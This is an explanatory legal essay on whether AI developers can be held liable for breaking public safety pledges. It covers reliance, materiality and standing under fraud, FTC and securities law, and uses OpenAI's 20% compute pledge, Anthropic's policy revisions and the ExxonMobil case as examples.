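# When an AI Company Breaks a Safety Promise Made to the Public: Materiality, Reliance and Standing

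## Public safety pledges and laws made for buyers

A safety pledge is a company's public statement that it will take, or is taking, specific steps to prevent serious harm from its AI systems. The developers of the most capable AI models have made many such pledges since 2023, covering harms that include catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. Such a catastrophe would harm people who have never used the developer's products. American law on false statements, however, developed around sales and mainly protects people who bought or invested in something because of what a seller told them. It offers much less to a non-buyer, someone who neither bought the product nor invested in the company but could be harmed by its conduct.

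Companies also change their pledges. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the stronger safeguards might prove impossible without collective action, and introduced a list of safety goals that it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause in case competitors did not match Anthropic's safeguards, and that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in operation. Some people still complained that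 the company had let the commitment look more binding than it was. Anthropic has kept revising the document, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

Openly revising a conditional promise is very different from fraud. But if a developer tells the public that it keeps certain safeguards against catastrophe in place, then abandons them without saying so, and no catastrophe has yet happened, it is unclear who has suffered a legal wrong. The subscriber got the working chatbot she paid for. The shareholder's stock may not have changed in price. Everybody else now faces a somewhat greater risk than the developer led them to believe, but none of them has lost anything that a court could measure.

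Developers make safety pledges in charters, such as the one OpenAI published in 2018, in blog posts, in safety frameworks, and in commitments to governments, such as those that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. By Williams and Freund's count, 11 more companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic did, and California now requires them of large developers under SB 53. A commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act on a broken promise to consumers wherever the company made it.

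### A buyer and a bystander

The basic legal terms are easiest to see in an ordinary sale. The maker of an electric heater prints on the box that the heater switches itself off when it tips over, but has left out the shutoff switch to save money. A tenant reads the box, pays $90 for the heater and takes it home.

The words on the box are a deception, meaning a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to that person's decision. A statement is material if it is important enough to affect a decision, usually a purchase or an investment. The claim about the switch is material because people choose heaters with safety in mind, while a false claim about which factory painted the casing probably is not. Reliance means that the person suing acted because of the statement. If the tenant had grabbed the heater without reading the box, she could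 not show reliance, even though the claim was false. Her injury is the loss she can prove, perhaps $30 if heaters without the switch sell for $60. Causation means that the false claim caused that loss. If all heaters lose value in spring, she cannot blame the box for that drop. Standing is the right to bring a case, which usually requires that the person suing was injured. The tenant has standing because she lost the $30 herself.

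A neighbor on the other side of a thin wall neither bought the heater nor saw its box. He may be in more danger from the missing switch than the tenant is, because he doesn't know the heater is there. But he cannot show reliance, because he made no decision based on the maker's words, and he cannot show injury until something burns. If the building catches fire, he can sue, but his claim will be that the maker was careless about his safety, not that it broke its promise.

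Courts have long treated deceiving someone and physically endangering them as different wrongs. Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky, in *The Place of Reliance in Fraud* (2006), discuss *Langridge v. Levy*, an English case of 1837 in which a gun seller lied to a father about who had made a gun that later burst in his son's hands. On their reading, the son won because the seller had knowingly put him in physical danger, even though the lie was told to his father. They find the same pattern in a 1997 California case, where school administrators allegedly wrote glowing references for a man they knew had harassed students, and a girl at his next school said that he molested her. The court let her claim proceed although she had never read the letters. In both cases, though, the plaintiff sued after a physical injury, so neither helps someone who has been put in danger but not yet hurt.

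Losing money is not enough to win either, if the lie was told to somebody else. In *Rosen v. Spanierman* (1990), an art dealer allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture, and the wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. An appeals court threw out her fraud claim because the dealer's statement about the painting had never misled her. In *Summit Properties v. Hoechst Celanese* (2000), homeowners alleged that manufacturers had promoted a defective plumbing system by misleading builders, plumbers and the officials who write building codes. The homeowners conceded that they had not relied on the misleading statements, directly or indirectly, and they lost too. The second case is especially relevant to safety pledges, because officials are often their most attentive audience.

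### How the buyer came to the center

English judges had no general rule against lying until 1789. *Early History Of Deceit*, a section of an older contracts treatise, traces the change to *Pasley v. Freeman*, a case about a man who falsely vouched for another person's credit. Under the resulting rule, as summarized in *Tort of Deceit Set Out*, a person is liable for a false statement made with intent to defraud the plaintiff if the plaintiff suffers damage from it. The liar need not have gained anything. This became the tort of deceit (a tort is a private wrong for which the victim can sue).

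Gergen (2018), in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, describes the old tort of deceit as a wrong between two people, in which one tries to influence what the other thinks and does. A liar was therefore liable only to the people he had meant to influence. In a 1928 Michigan case, company officers had published false financial information to sell the company's bonds. People who read the same information and bought the company's stock instead recovered nothing, because the officers had not been trying to influence them. American courts later extended liability to anyone whose reliance the speaker had "reason to expect". Gergen argues that this reform perversely led judges to ask whether the victim's reliance was reasonable. On that ground, they dismissed most of the suits by graduates who said that low-ranked law schools had misled them with employment statistics. Courts in other common-law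 countries do not let a fraudster argue that the victim's reliance was unreasonable. Even the wider American rule, however, covers only people who acted on the statement.

Federal law at first protected honest sellers who lost trade to dishonest ones. When Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914, Section 5 outlawed only "unfair methods of competition". The FTC used it in the 1920s against Marmola, a weight-loss remedy made partly from dried thyroid, which the agency found unsafe to take without medical advice. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the advertisements were dangerously misleading but ruled against the agency because nobody had proved that Marmola's competitors had lost any business. In response, Congress passed the Wheeler-Lea Act in 1938, adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5. By the FTC's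 own account, the amendment put the focus on injury to consumers and spared the agency from having to prove harm to other, equally shady sellers.

The agency thus came to protect consumers in place of competitors. The statute's wording is broader. Its opening sentence, under the heading *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, forbids deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce" and does not mention buyers. The focus on buyers comes from how the FTC has interpreted the word "deceptive".

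Investors got their own statutes in the same decade. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies that offer securities to the public to disclose certain facts about themselves. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading and created the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the 1934 act, the commission issued Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court eased the investor's burden by allowing courts to presume that someone who bought at the market price had relied on the public misstatements behind that price. Goldberg and colleagues stress that the company can rebut this presumption and that the remedy is still for people whom a fraud has duped into trading.

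### Why courts and legislatures kept the limits

Judges have worried above all about where liability would end. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a New York case of 1931, a finance company had lent money to a rubber business in reliance on an inaccurate balance sheet that accountants had certified. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable for mere negligence because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That concern is strongest for a pledge to protect humanity from catastrophe, because the class includes everyone. But Cardozo was writing about careless mistakes, and he let the lender's fraud claim go forward, so his argument gives less protection to a developer that knew its statement was false.

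Another concern is lawsuits that mainly benefit the lawyers. Until 2004, a private citizen could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, even if nobody had relied on a company's statement or been harmed by it. Voters then restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property. That restriction now applies to the four advocacy groups that filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI developers.

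Free speech is another reason, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that generally favors restraint in regulation, explained in comments to the FTC in 2026. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protected a man who lied about winning a military medal. ICLE argues that governments can punish fraud because a fraud case requires much more than proof that a statement was false, and that they have more freedom to regulate advertising than other speech. ICLE was writing about chatbots' answers, and its argument applies only partly to safety pledges. A page that tells business customers how a developer tests its models looks a lot like advertising, while a developer's essay on the dangers of AI looks more like public debate.

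The last reason is that federal judges refuse to hear what they call generalized grievances, complaints that the plaintiff shares with the whole public, and leave them to voters and legislators. A small increase in everyone's risk of catastrophe closely fits that description. The Supreme Court took a similar line with the FTC in the Marmola case: "If broader powers be desirable they must be conferred by Congress."

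An obvious objection to the reliance requirement is that it leaves harm to third parties unpoliced. Goldberg and colleagues, who defend the requirement, grant that it looks dysfunctional to anyone who thinks tort law exists to deter wrongdoing and compensate victims. They reply that tort law has another purpose, to let a person seek redress from someone who has wronged her in particular, and that a lie she never heard did not defraud her. Green, in *Apportionment, Victim Reliance, and Fraud*, is not persuaded and sees reliance as little more than a way to prove causation or perhaps harm. The dispute matters more for a safety pledge than for a painting, because the subscriber who might sue has only a few months' fees at stake, while the people with the most to lose must wait for the catastrophe, after which perhaps no company would have enough money to pay them. Goldberg and colleagues would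 not extend the tort to fix this, but they accept that a legislature may want more deterrence and can pass a statute to get it.

### Private plaintiffs and public enforcers

Legislatures have protected consumers from deceptive selling mainly through public enforcers, which are government bodies that can sue in the public's name, such as the FTC or a state attorney general. The FTC never had enough staff to police deceptive selling nationwide, and from the 1950s the states passed their own versions of its statute. By 1981 every state had one. Almost all of them later let consumers sue as well, to make up for their own officials' limited resources.

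A consumer and an official who sue under the same statute may have to prove different things. In *Weinberg v. Sun Co.* (2001), a driver sued over advertisements for Sunoco's high-octane gasoline on behalf of everyone who had bought it. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a private plaintiff must show that he bought the gasoline because he heard and believed the advertising, which the state's attorney general does not have to show. Courts in Massachusetts, New York and Illinois require private plaintiffs to show only that the deception caused their loss. The FTC, as Goldberg and colleagues describe its position, can win without showing that the seller meant to deceive, or that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it. This is a large advantage when a company has broken a pledge but no victim has yet appeared, and it helps explain why state officials have taken the lead against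 OpenAI, as in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) still requires materiality. It treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice of, or conduct regarding, a product. The FTC (2016) repeated the test in a later policy statement limited to commercial speech. Materiality is fairly easy to establish, because the agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. It also treats a finding of materiality as a finding that injury is likely, on the ground that "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". So the FTC need not identify a buyer who lost money, but its case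 still depends on a hypothetical buyer who would probably have chosen differently had she known the truth.

In the heater case, the FTC does not have to find the tenant, because a safety switch obviously matters to people who buy heaters. Suppose instead that the maker had falsely promised on its website to keep its factory from polluting a river. The people downstream would care a great deal, but the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect people shopping for heaters. A pledge about catastrophic risk resembles both promises, because it concerns the safety of the product, but mostly the safety of people who are not buying it.

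## What was promised, and whether the statement was false

The claim on the heater box was false when the maker printed it, and anyone could prove that by opening the casing. Safety pledges are often harder to check because they concern the future. If a developer promises in January to test every new model and stops testing in June, the promise was not a false statement of fact. Contract law ordinarily governs broken promises, but it is little help here because members of the public have usually given the company nothing in exchange for its pledge.

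A promise does, however, imply that the speaker now intends to keep it. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice*, an English case of 1885, company directors borrowed money from the public, saying it would be used to improve the company's buildings and buy horses and vans, when they really meant to pay off pressing debts. The court held them liable for deceit, and one judge remarked that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American law follows the same rule. Under section 530 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a statement of intention is fraudulent if the speaker does not have that intention. Lawyers call this promissory fraud.

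### Insincere promises, abandoned promises and false assurances

Suppose the heater maker announces in January that for the next four years it will test every heater before selling it, but by the end of the year it has tested hardly any. Whether it deceived anyone depends on what it intended in January and what it said afterwards.

If the maker never meant to run the tests, the announcement was promissory fraud. That intention is hard to prove because, under the Restatement's commentary, a failure to perform does not by itself show that the promise was insincere. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), a dispute over an unpaid finder's fee, California's Supreme Court noted that courts had inferred a dishonest intention when, for instance, the person making the promise was insolvent, quickly repudiated it, never tried to perform, or kept giving assurances after it was clear that he would not perform.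 With a safety pledge, the best evidence would probably be internal, such as a budget, drawn up before the announcement, that left no money for the tests.

If the maker sincerely planned the tests but dropped them in June to save money, the January announcement was honest, and abandoning the plan does not make it fraudulent. Test records from the spring and a dated decision to stop would support the maker's account. The maker may still have a duty to disclose the change, because section 551 of the Restatement requires a party to a business deal who learns that its earlier statement is no longer true to tell the other party before the deal closes. That duty protects a shop about to order heaters, but not the next-door neighbor. An announcement that stays on the maker's website may also mislead a customer who reads it in July, and the FTC could act on that without proving intent.

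Suppose a heater maker pledges in January to test every heater, then writes in September that it does. Its intentions in January no longer matter, because the September statement is about the present, and the factory's records will show whether it is true. In a fraud case the plaintiff must also show that the maker knew the statement was false or didn't care, but that is easier to prove than what executives privately planned months earlier. A later assurance can therefore be a better basis for a lawsuit than the original pledge. Vague praise of one's own safety, known as puffery, usually can't be proved false.

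### Clauses that let a company revise its pledge

Many developers reserve the right to change their safety frameworks. Anthropic's old policy did so in its footnote about competitors, and in April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company was signaling that nothing it said about AI safety was "carved in stone".

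Such a clause narrows the promise. The company has promised to follow its policy only until the stated condition occurs or it publishes a new version, so a change that the clause allows does not break the promise. The clause also makes promissory fraud harder to prove, because a company that openly reserves the right to change its policy has not claimed a fixed intention to keep it.

But a company must actually use the clause. If it stops following its framework and leaves the old version online, it has broken the pledge as published. OpenAI also said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders can check that commitment too. A right to change future plans cannot excuse a false statement that a safeguard is already in place. A clause that few people notice may also fail to correct a misleading headline. The FTC's policy statement on deception warns that fine print can be insufficient,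 which is relevant to the complaints about Anthropic's promise to pause.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, twice pledged a share of the company's compute, or computing power, to this work. They first wrote that the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later they repeated the percentage, said it would be spread "over the next four years", and gave its purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

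The percentage applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company had until July 2027 to provide it. The compute was for a research problem. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Sutskever and Leike warned that research priorities would change and that success was not guaranteed, but they did not reserve a right to reduce the compute.

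Much of the public understood the promise to be larger. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and reported that the pledge covered compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". A year later, five US senators (2024) asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to safety research.

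Florida used a similar shorthand when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman made the pledge in 2022 and that the team was to receive 20% of "OpenAI's computing power" (para. 139). It gives no starting date for the calculation and no deadline. It also alleges that OpenAI provided only 1% to 2%, and quotes a researcher who said that most of this was on the oldest cluster "with the worst chips" (para. 140).

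The 2022 date looks like a mistake, because paragraph 139 also quotes a warning about "human extinction" from the July 2023 announcement. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* gives the year as 2023 and includes the four-year period. Florida took both paragraphs from a magazine article, and its deception and fraud counts do not mention the compute pledge. The year is easy to correct, but leaving out "secured to date" could change whether OpenAI broke its promise.

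### How the wording changes the arithmetic

For example, suppose a developer's chips can do 100 units of work a year when it makes the pledge, and its capacity then doubles every year. Over four years it has 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units of compute. If it promised 20% of all its compute, it owes 300 units.

If OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had at the start, it owes much less, but the amount is still unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. In the example, 20% of the original capacity every year comes to 80 units, and 5% a year comes to 20.

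If the developer actually provides 2% of its growing capacity each year, the total is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 units. If it provides 1%, the total is 15.

| What the developer promised | Units owed over four years | If it provides 1% (15 units) | If it provides 2% (30 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of its starting capacity each year | 20 | Broken | Kept |
| 20% of its starting capacity each year | 80 | Broken | Broken |
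| 20% of all its compute | 300 | Broken | Broken |

Faster growth widens the gap. If capacity triples each year, the developer has 4,000 units over the four years. One percent of that is 40 units, twice what the most lenient reading requires, and 2% is 80 units, exactly what the stricter reading based on starting capacity requires. The "all its compute" reading requires 800 units. A fast-growing company can therefore keep a pledge tied to its starting capacity while devoting a tiny share of its compute to safety.

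Florida's figure of 1% to 2% could therefore be consistent with a flagrant breach or with no breach. The state would have to establish what total the percentage was measured against and which months it covered. The word "secured" is also ambiguous. It might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would increase the amount of computing power it owed.

A speaker can be liable for an ambiguous statement. Under section 527 of the Restatement, someone who knows that a statement has both a true and a false meaning commits fraud if they intend people to take the false one, or are recklessly indifferent to which they take. The FTC's test is stricter because the seller's intent doesn't matter. If reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Careful readers of OpenAI's full sentence in 2023 could see the base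 for its percentage and the period it covered. The shorthand that followed is easier to challenge as misleading, at least where OpenAI's own people used it.

### Whether OpenAI broke the promise or lied about it

Kahn's reporting is more useful here than Florida's complaint because it measures the team's share against the right base, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20% of that compute, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. This is good evidence that the team got less than people expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because it covers one team for less than a quarter of the four years. As of December 2026, the deadline has not passed.

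Proving that OpenAI was insincere from the start would be harder still. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, briefly fired Altman. That suggests a sincere promise that the company later abandoned. Another source said that the team had struggled for compute from the beginning, which fits better with a promise that OpenAI never meant to keep. The lack of any agreed way to calculate the 20% could equally reflect insincerity or haste. A court might also have to decide whose intention counted, because Sutskever and Leike wrote the pledge but other executives decided who got the chips. OpenAI's internal budgets from the summer of 2023 would probably be better evidence on these questions than interviews with former staff.

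OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it answered the senators. It told them that in July 2023 it had promised to devote at least a fifth of the compute it had by then to AI safety over several years, and that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company. "We continue to uphold this commitment," it wrote. On August 1, 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to LatestLY. The Decoder noted that Leike had already accused the company of breaking the pledge. When Florida sued two years later, OpenAI defended its safety mechanisms, according to Semafor's *Florida sues OpenAI over safety concerns* (2026). Its response in NBC News' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) addressed the allegations about children.

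OpenAI is right that it never promised all of the compute to one team. But it originally promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than "safety efforts". It also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI reached 20% in 2024 by counting that existing work, it changed what the promise covered while claiming to keep it.

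The assurance to the senators is therefore the statement easiest to challenge as false. Altman's post that the company was "committed" to the 20% was mostly a renewed promise, but "we continue to uphold this commitment" was a claim about what OpenAI was doing in the summer of 2024. OpenAI's records could show whether it had by then provided a meaningful amount of compute for the promised research, or at least had a schedule for doing so by July 2027. If it had done neither, the assurance was misleading, even if everyone involved was sincere in 2023.

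### A checklist for reading a safety pledge

- Exact words: What did the company write, as opposed to what newspapers or officials later repeated? Small differences matter, as in the 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for its GPT-5.3-Codex model.
- Speaker: Did the company publish the pledge, or did one executive post it? Did that person control the money or chips needed to keep it?
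- Audience: Was the company addressing customers, investors, officials or somebody else? The superalignment announcement was partly a job advertisement, so researchers who joined the team may have relied on it more than any subscriber did.
- Date: What did the company know and intend on the day it made the pledge?
- Base: If the pledge contains a percentage, what is it a percentage of, and does that amount grow?
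- Deadline: Has it passed, and did the company promise anything along the way?
- Revision clause: What may the company change, under what conditions, and must it tell the public?
- Later assurances: Has the company since claimed to be keeping the pledge, and did it change the terms when it did so?

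## Whether the statement mattered to a buyer or an investor

Investigators who prove that a developer's assurance about its safeguards was false when it was made must still show that it was material to a customer's or an investor's decision. Under consumer and securities law, it is not enough that the truth might have led a member of the public to join a protest or write to her senator.

### The consumer test

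Under the FTC's test, a statement is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it, so the test covers more than the decision to buy. In 1982 the agency filed a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for replacing an oil filter, which mattered to people who already owned the car. By the same reasoning, a false safety pledge could be material if it persuaded a subscriber not to cancel or a hospital to use a model for riskier work.

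The FTC also has to show only that consumers would probably act on a claim, not that acting on it would be sensible. This helps in cases about catastrophic risk, where a subscriber's decision to cancel her $20 plan might seem pointless because it does not noticeably reduce the chance of a disaster. But the same rule can defeat a case, because under the policy statement a real difference between two products is immaterial if consumers are unlikely to act on it. If people choose a chatbot purely on price and speed, even a lie about a great danger it poses to the world is immaterial.

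In most cases the FTC can presume that express claims and safety claims are material. For express claims, it adopted the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business would not promote something unless it believed customers were interested. The agency does not automatically presume that an implied claim is material, but it will infer this if evidence shows that the company meant to make the claim.

If a developer's sales brochure says it tests every model for help with biological weapons, the developer has made an express safety claim, and the FTC would start with a strong case. The presumption of materiality makes less sense for a safety framework that a developer published because a government asked for it or a statute required it. Publishing it does not show that the developer thought customers cared. The developer could also argue that product safety means the safety of the person using the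 product, as with a heater or a tire. The FTC might answer that a catastrophe could also kill subscribers.

A company can rebut either presumption, because the FTC promises always to consider "relevant and competent evidence" against it. The policy statement does not specify what evidence would be enough, but it lists what can prove materiality when no presumption applies: a higher price for a product with the claimed feature, a reliable survey, or credible testimony. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the Commission agreed that a large price gap between Anacin and plain aspirin would have supported a finding of materiality, because it would suggest that buyers paid extra for a supposedly special ingredient.

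A developer would presumably offer the opposite kind of evidence. It might show that few customers had heard of the pledge, that business clients never asked about it before signing, or that cancellations did not rise after newspapers reported the breach. The last point would be weaker than it looks, because customers may stay to avoid the nuisance of moving years of saved conversations, or because they trust the competitors even less.

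### The investor test

The Supreme Court set the standard for investors in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about information given to shareholders before a vote. A fact that the company left out is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would have mattered to a reasonable shareholder's vote. In other words, disclosing it would likely have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available to investors. The Court was concerned that if the standard were too low, companies might protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

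The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988) extended this test to Rule 10b-5. Basic, a manufacturing company, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been meeting representatives of the eventual buyer. Shareholders who sold before the company announced the merger in December 1978 said the denials had cost them money. Merger talks often fail, so it was unclear when they became material.

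The Court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude for the company. It agreed with an earlier judge that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death", so merger talks can become material while they are still likely to fail. This reasoning seems promising when applied to a catastrophe that would destroy an AI developer.

The U.S. Supreme Court has rejected the idea that denying a fact makes it material. A false statement is not enough "if the misrepresented fact is otherwise insignificant". An investor would therefore have to show that the safeguard itself mattered, even if the developer lied brazenly about it.

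In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, the Court did not say how large the product of an event's probability and magnitude must be for the event to be material. According to a legal commentary on the case, the threshold could be $1 million, $10 million or some other sum. The commentary adds that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. That bias would help investors who sued after an AI catastrophe, but not those who sued before one.

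### A million deaths in an investor's arithmetic

Every input in this illustrative calculation is an assumption. A developer worth $850 billion secretly abandons a safeguard, which adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and kill a million people. The expected loss is that probability multiplied by the size of the loss.

Investors' expected loss is 0.1% of $850 billion, or $850 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the disaster would cost the public $10 trillion, and 0.1% of that is $10 billion. The public's expected loss is about twelve times the investors', even without counting injuries or damaged property.

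Accountants have a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is probably immaterial. Five percent of this company's value is $42.5 billion, and the investors' expected loss is a fiftieth of that. Changing the assumptions shows how little the test responds to the harm:

| Assumptions | Investors' expected loss | Share of company's value | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance, 1 million deaths, $850 billion company | $850 million | 0.1% | $10 billion |
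| The same, but 10 million deaths | $850 million | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| The same as the first row, but an $85 billion company | $85 million | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| The same as the first row, but a 5% chance | $42.5 billion | 5% | $500 billion |

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so once a disaster is bad enough to destroy the company, further deaths add nothing to their loss. A breach meets the 5% threshold for materiality only if it raises the chance of the company's ruin by five percentage points, and by then the public's expected loss is half a trillion dollars.

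An investor might reply that a catastrophe would also damage her other investments and might kill her. Both are good reasons to care, but *Basic* measures an event's magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity", which suggests counting the effects on the company rather than on its shareholders' lives or other investments.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that American securities law uses financial materiality, which covers what matters to investors. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards also require companies to consider impact materiality, which covers what their activities do to other people, even if the harm never costs the company anything. Considering both, known as double materiality, would bring the public's $10 billion into the assessment. But none of the ten topics in those standards specifically addresses AI. A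 duty to report a risk also doesn't require a company to reduce it, although injuries at American mines did fall after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

### Why a small percentage can still be material

The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff rejected the 5% rule as a safe harbor in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which considers a company that has overstated its income by 4% and wants to leave the error uncorrected. The staff accepted 5% as a first step in assessing materiality but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

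The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small misstatement material. Some could apply to a safety pledge, such as when the misstatement affects the company's compliance with regulations, concerns a part of the business that management has called important, or raises executives' pay. A misstatement is not material just because it was deliberate, but the intent can be evidence that managers thought investors would care. Managers should also consider any significant market reaction they expect.

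These are staff views about financial statements, without the force of a Commission rule. According to the text in the Federal Register (1999), the bulletin is not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. Applying its 5% figure to a company's whole value, as in the calculation above, is therefore only an analogy. The figure does not give a developer permission to lie, and courts are not bound by the bulletin's list of exceptions.

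The Supreme Court has also rejected a numerical cutoff for evidence of harm. Matrixx, the maker of Zicam, withheld reports that Zicam, its main product, might have caused some users to lose their sense of smell. The Court unanimously upheld a ruling that such information could be material even without a statistically significant link, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*. Test results suggesting that an AI model could help someone make a weapon might likewise matter to investors long before anyone proved that it could. But Matrixx's investors had an obvious financial reason to worry about the company's main product, and the AI developer's investors would need a similar reason to worry about the test results.

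A breach could cost a developer money even without a catastrophe. Regulators might fine the company, business customers might leave, and researchers who joined because of the pledge might resign. In the example, if news of the breach reduced expected future profits by 5%, the company's value might fall by about $42.5 billion, which is fifty times the investors' expected loss from the disaster itself. A lawyer for the investors would therefore probably emphasize business losses, such as canceled contracts, much more than the danger to the million people.

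But these losses depend on how regulators and customers react. A regulator can impose a fine only if the breach violated some law, and customers will leave only if they care about the pledge. If customers don't care, the developer has a defense against the FTC and part of a defense against its investors. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore suggest that public authorities could make harms to outsiders financially material by holding companies accountable for them. Securities law would then reinforce the authorities' work but could not replace it.

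### New York's case against ExxonMobil

In 2018 New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil, accusing it of misleading investors about how it planned for climate regulation. The case is a useful comparison because it also concerned a company's public account of how it handled a long-term danger, and the state did not have to prove that anyone relied on it.

In 2013 several investors, including a group that represented nearly $3 trillion in assets, wrote to Exxon asking for the information. Exxon agreed to publish two reports, and in return, shareholders withdrew two proposals. In its forecasts of energy demand, Exxon assumed a "proxy cost" for carbon emissions that would reach about $80 a ton in most developed countries by 2040. When it assessed individual projects, it used separate, unpublished figures for the cost of emissions. The state alleged that Exxon had led the public to believe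 that the two sets of figures were the same.

In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, New York sued under the Martin Act, its securities fraud statute, and a related law against repeated fraud. Neither law required the state to prove reliance or intent to deceive, but it had to show materiality under the *TSC* test. Judge Ostrager (2019) dismissed the case after a twelve-day trial.

The state had said it would call investors who had been misled, but none testified. Its one investment analyst, from Wells Fargo, first read the reports about a year after Exxon published them, and they did not change his view of the company. Exxon's share price did not rise when the reports came out. The judge concluded that investors had "essentially ignored" them.

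The state also offered an event study, a statistical test of whether a piece of news moved a share price beyond its ordinary fluctuations. Its expert examined three announcements that had supposedly revealed the truth: a newspaper report of a California investigation, a report of a federal investigation, and a court filing by New York. The price fell by a statistically significant amount only after the first. Ostrager rejected the study, partly because news of an investigation is bad for any company, whether or not it has lied. The same problem would arise if an AI developer's shares fell on the day a state sued it. If a developer's shares do not trade publicly, there is no daily price to study.

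Two of the judge's other reasons pose particular problems for claims based on safety pledges. He wrote that no reasonable investor would make decisions based on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away. He also rejected a claim that Exxon should have written down the value of a gas facility at Mobile Bay, holding that the write-down would have been immaterial even on the state's figures because it was less than 1% of Exxon's market value. The expected loss in the illustrative calculation is smaller still, at 0.1%.

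Ostrager ruled against the state on materiality, but he also found that Exxon's disclosures were not misleading. His ruling therefore does not show that the state would have lost if it had proved that Exxon clearly lied. And because it is a trial court decision, it does not bind other judges.

The New York Attorney General (2020) argued in a letter to a federal court that the judge was wrong to consider only decisions to buy or sell shares. Investors also vote and press managers to change course, and the state had presented a witness from the New York City Comptroller's office whose team does both for the city's pension funds. The objection has some force, since the Supreme Court wrote the *TSC* test for shareholder votes. It could help in AI cases, because a shareholder who would never sell might still vote for an outside safety audit. But the attorney general chose not to appeal, so no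 higher court ruled on the argument.

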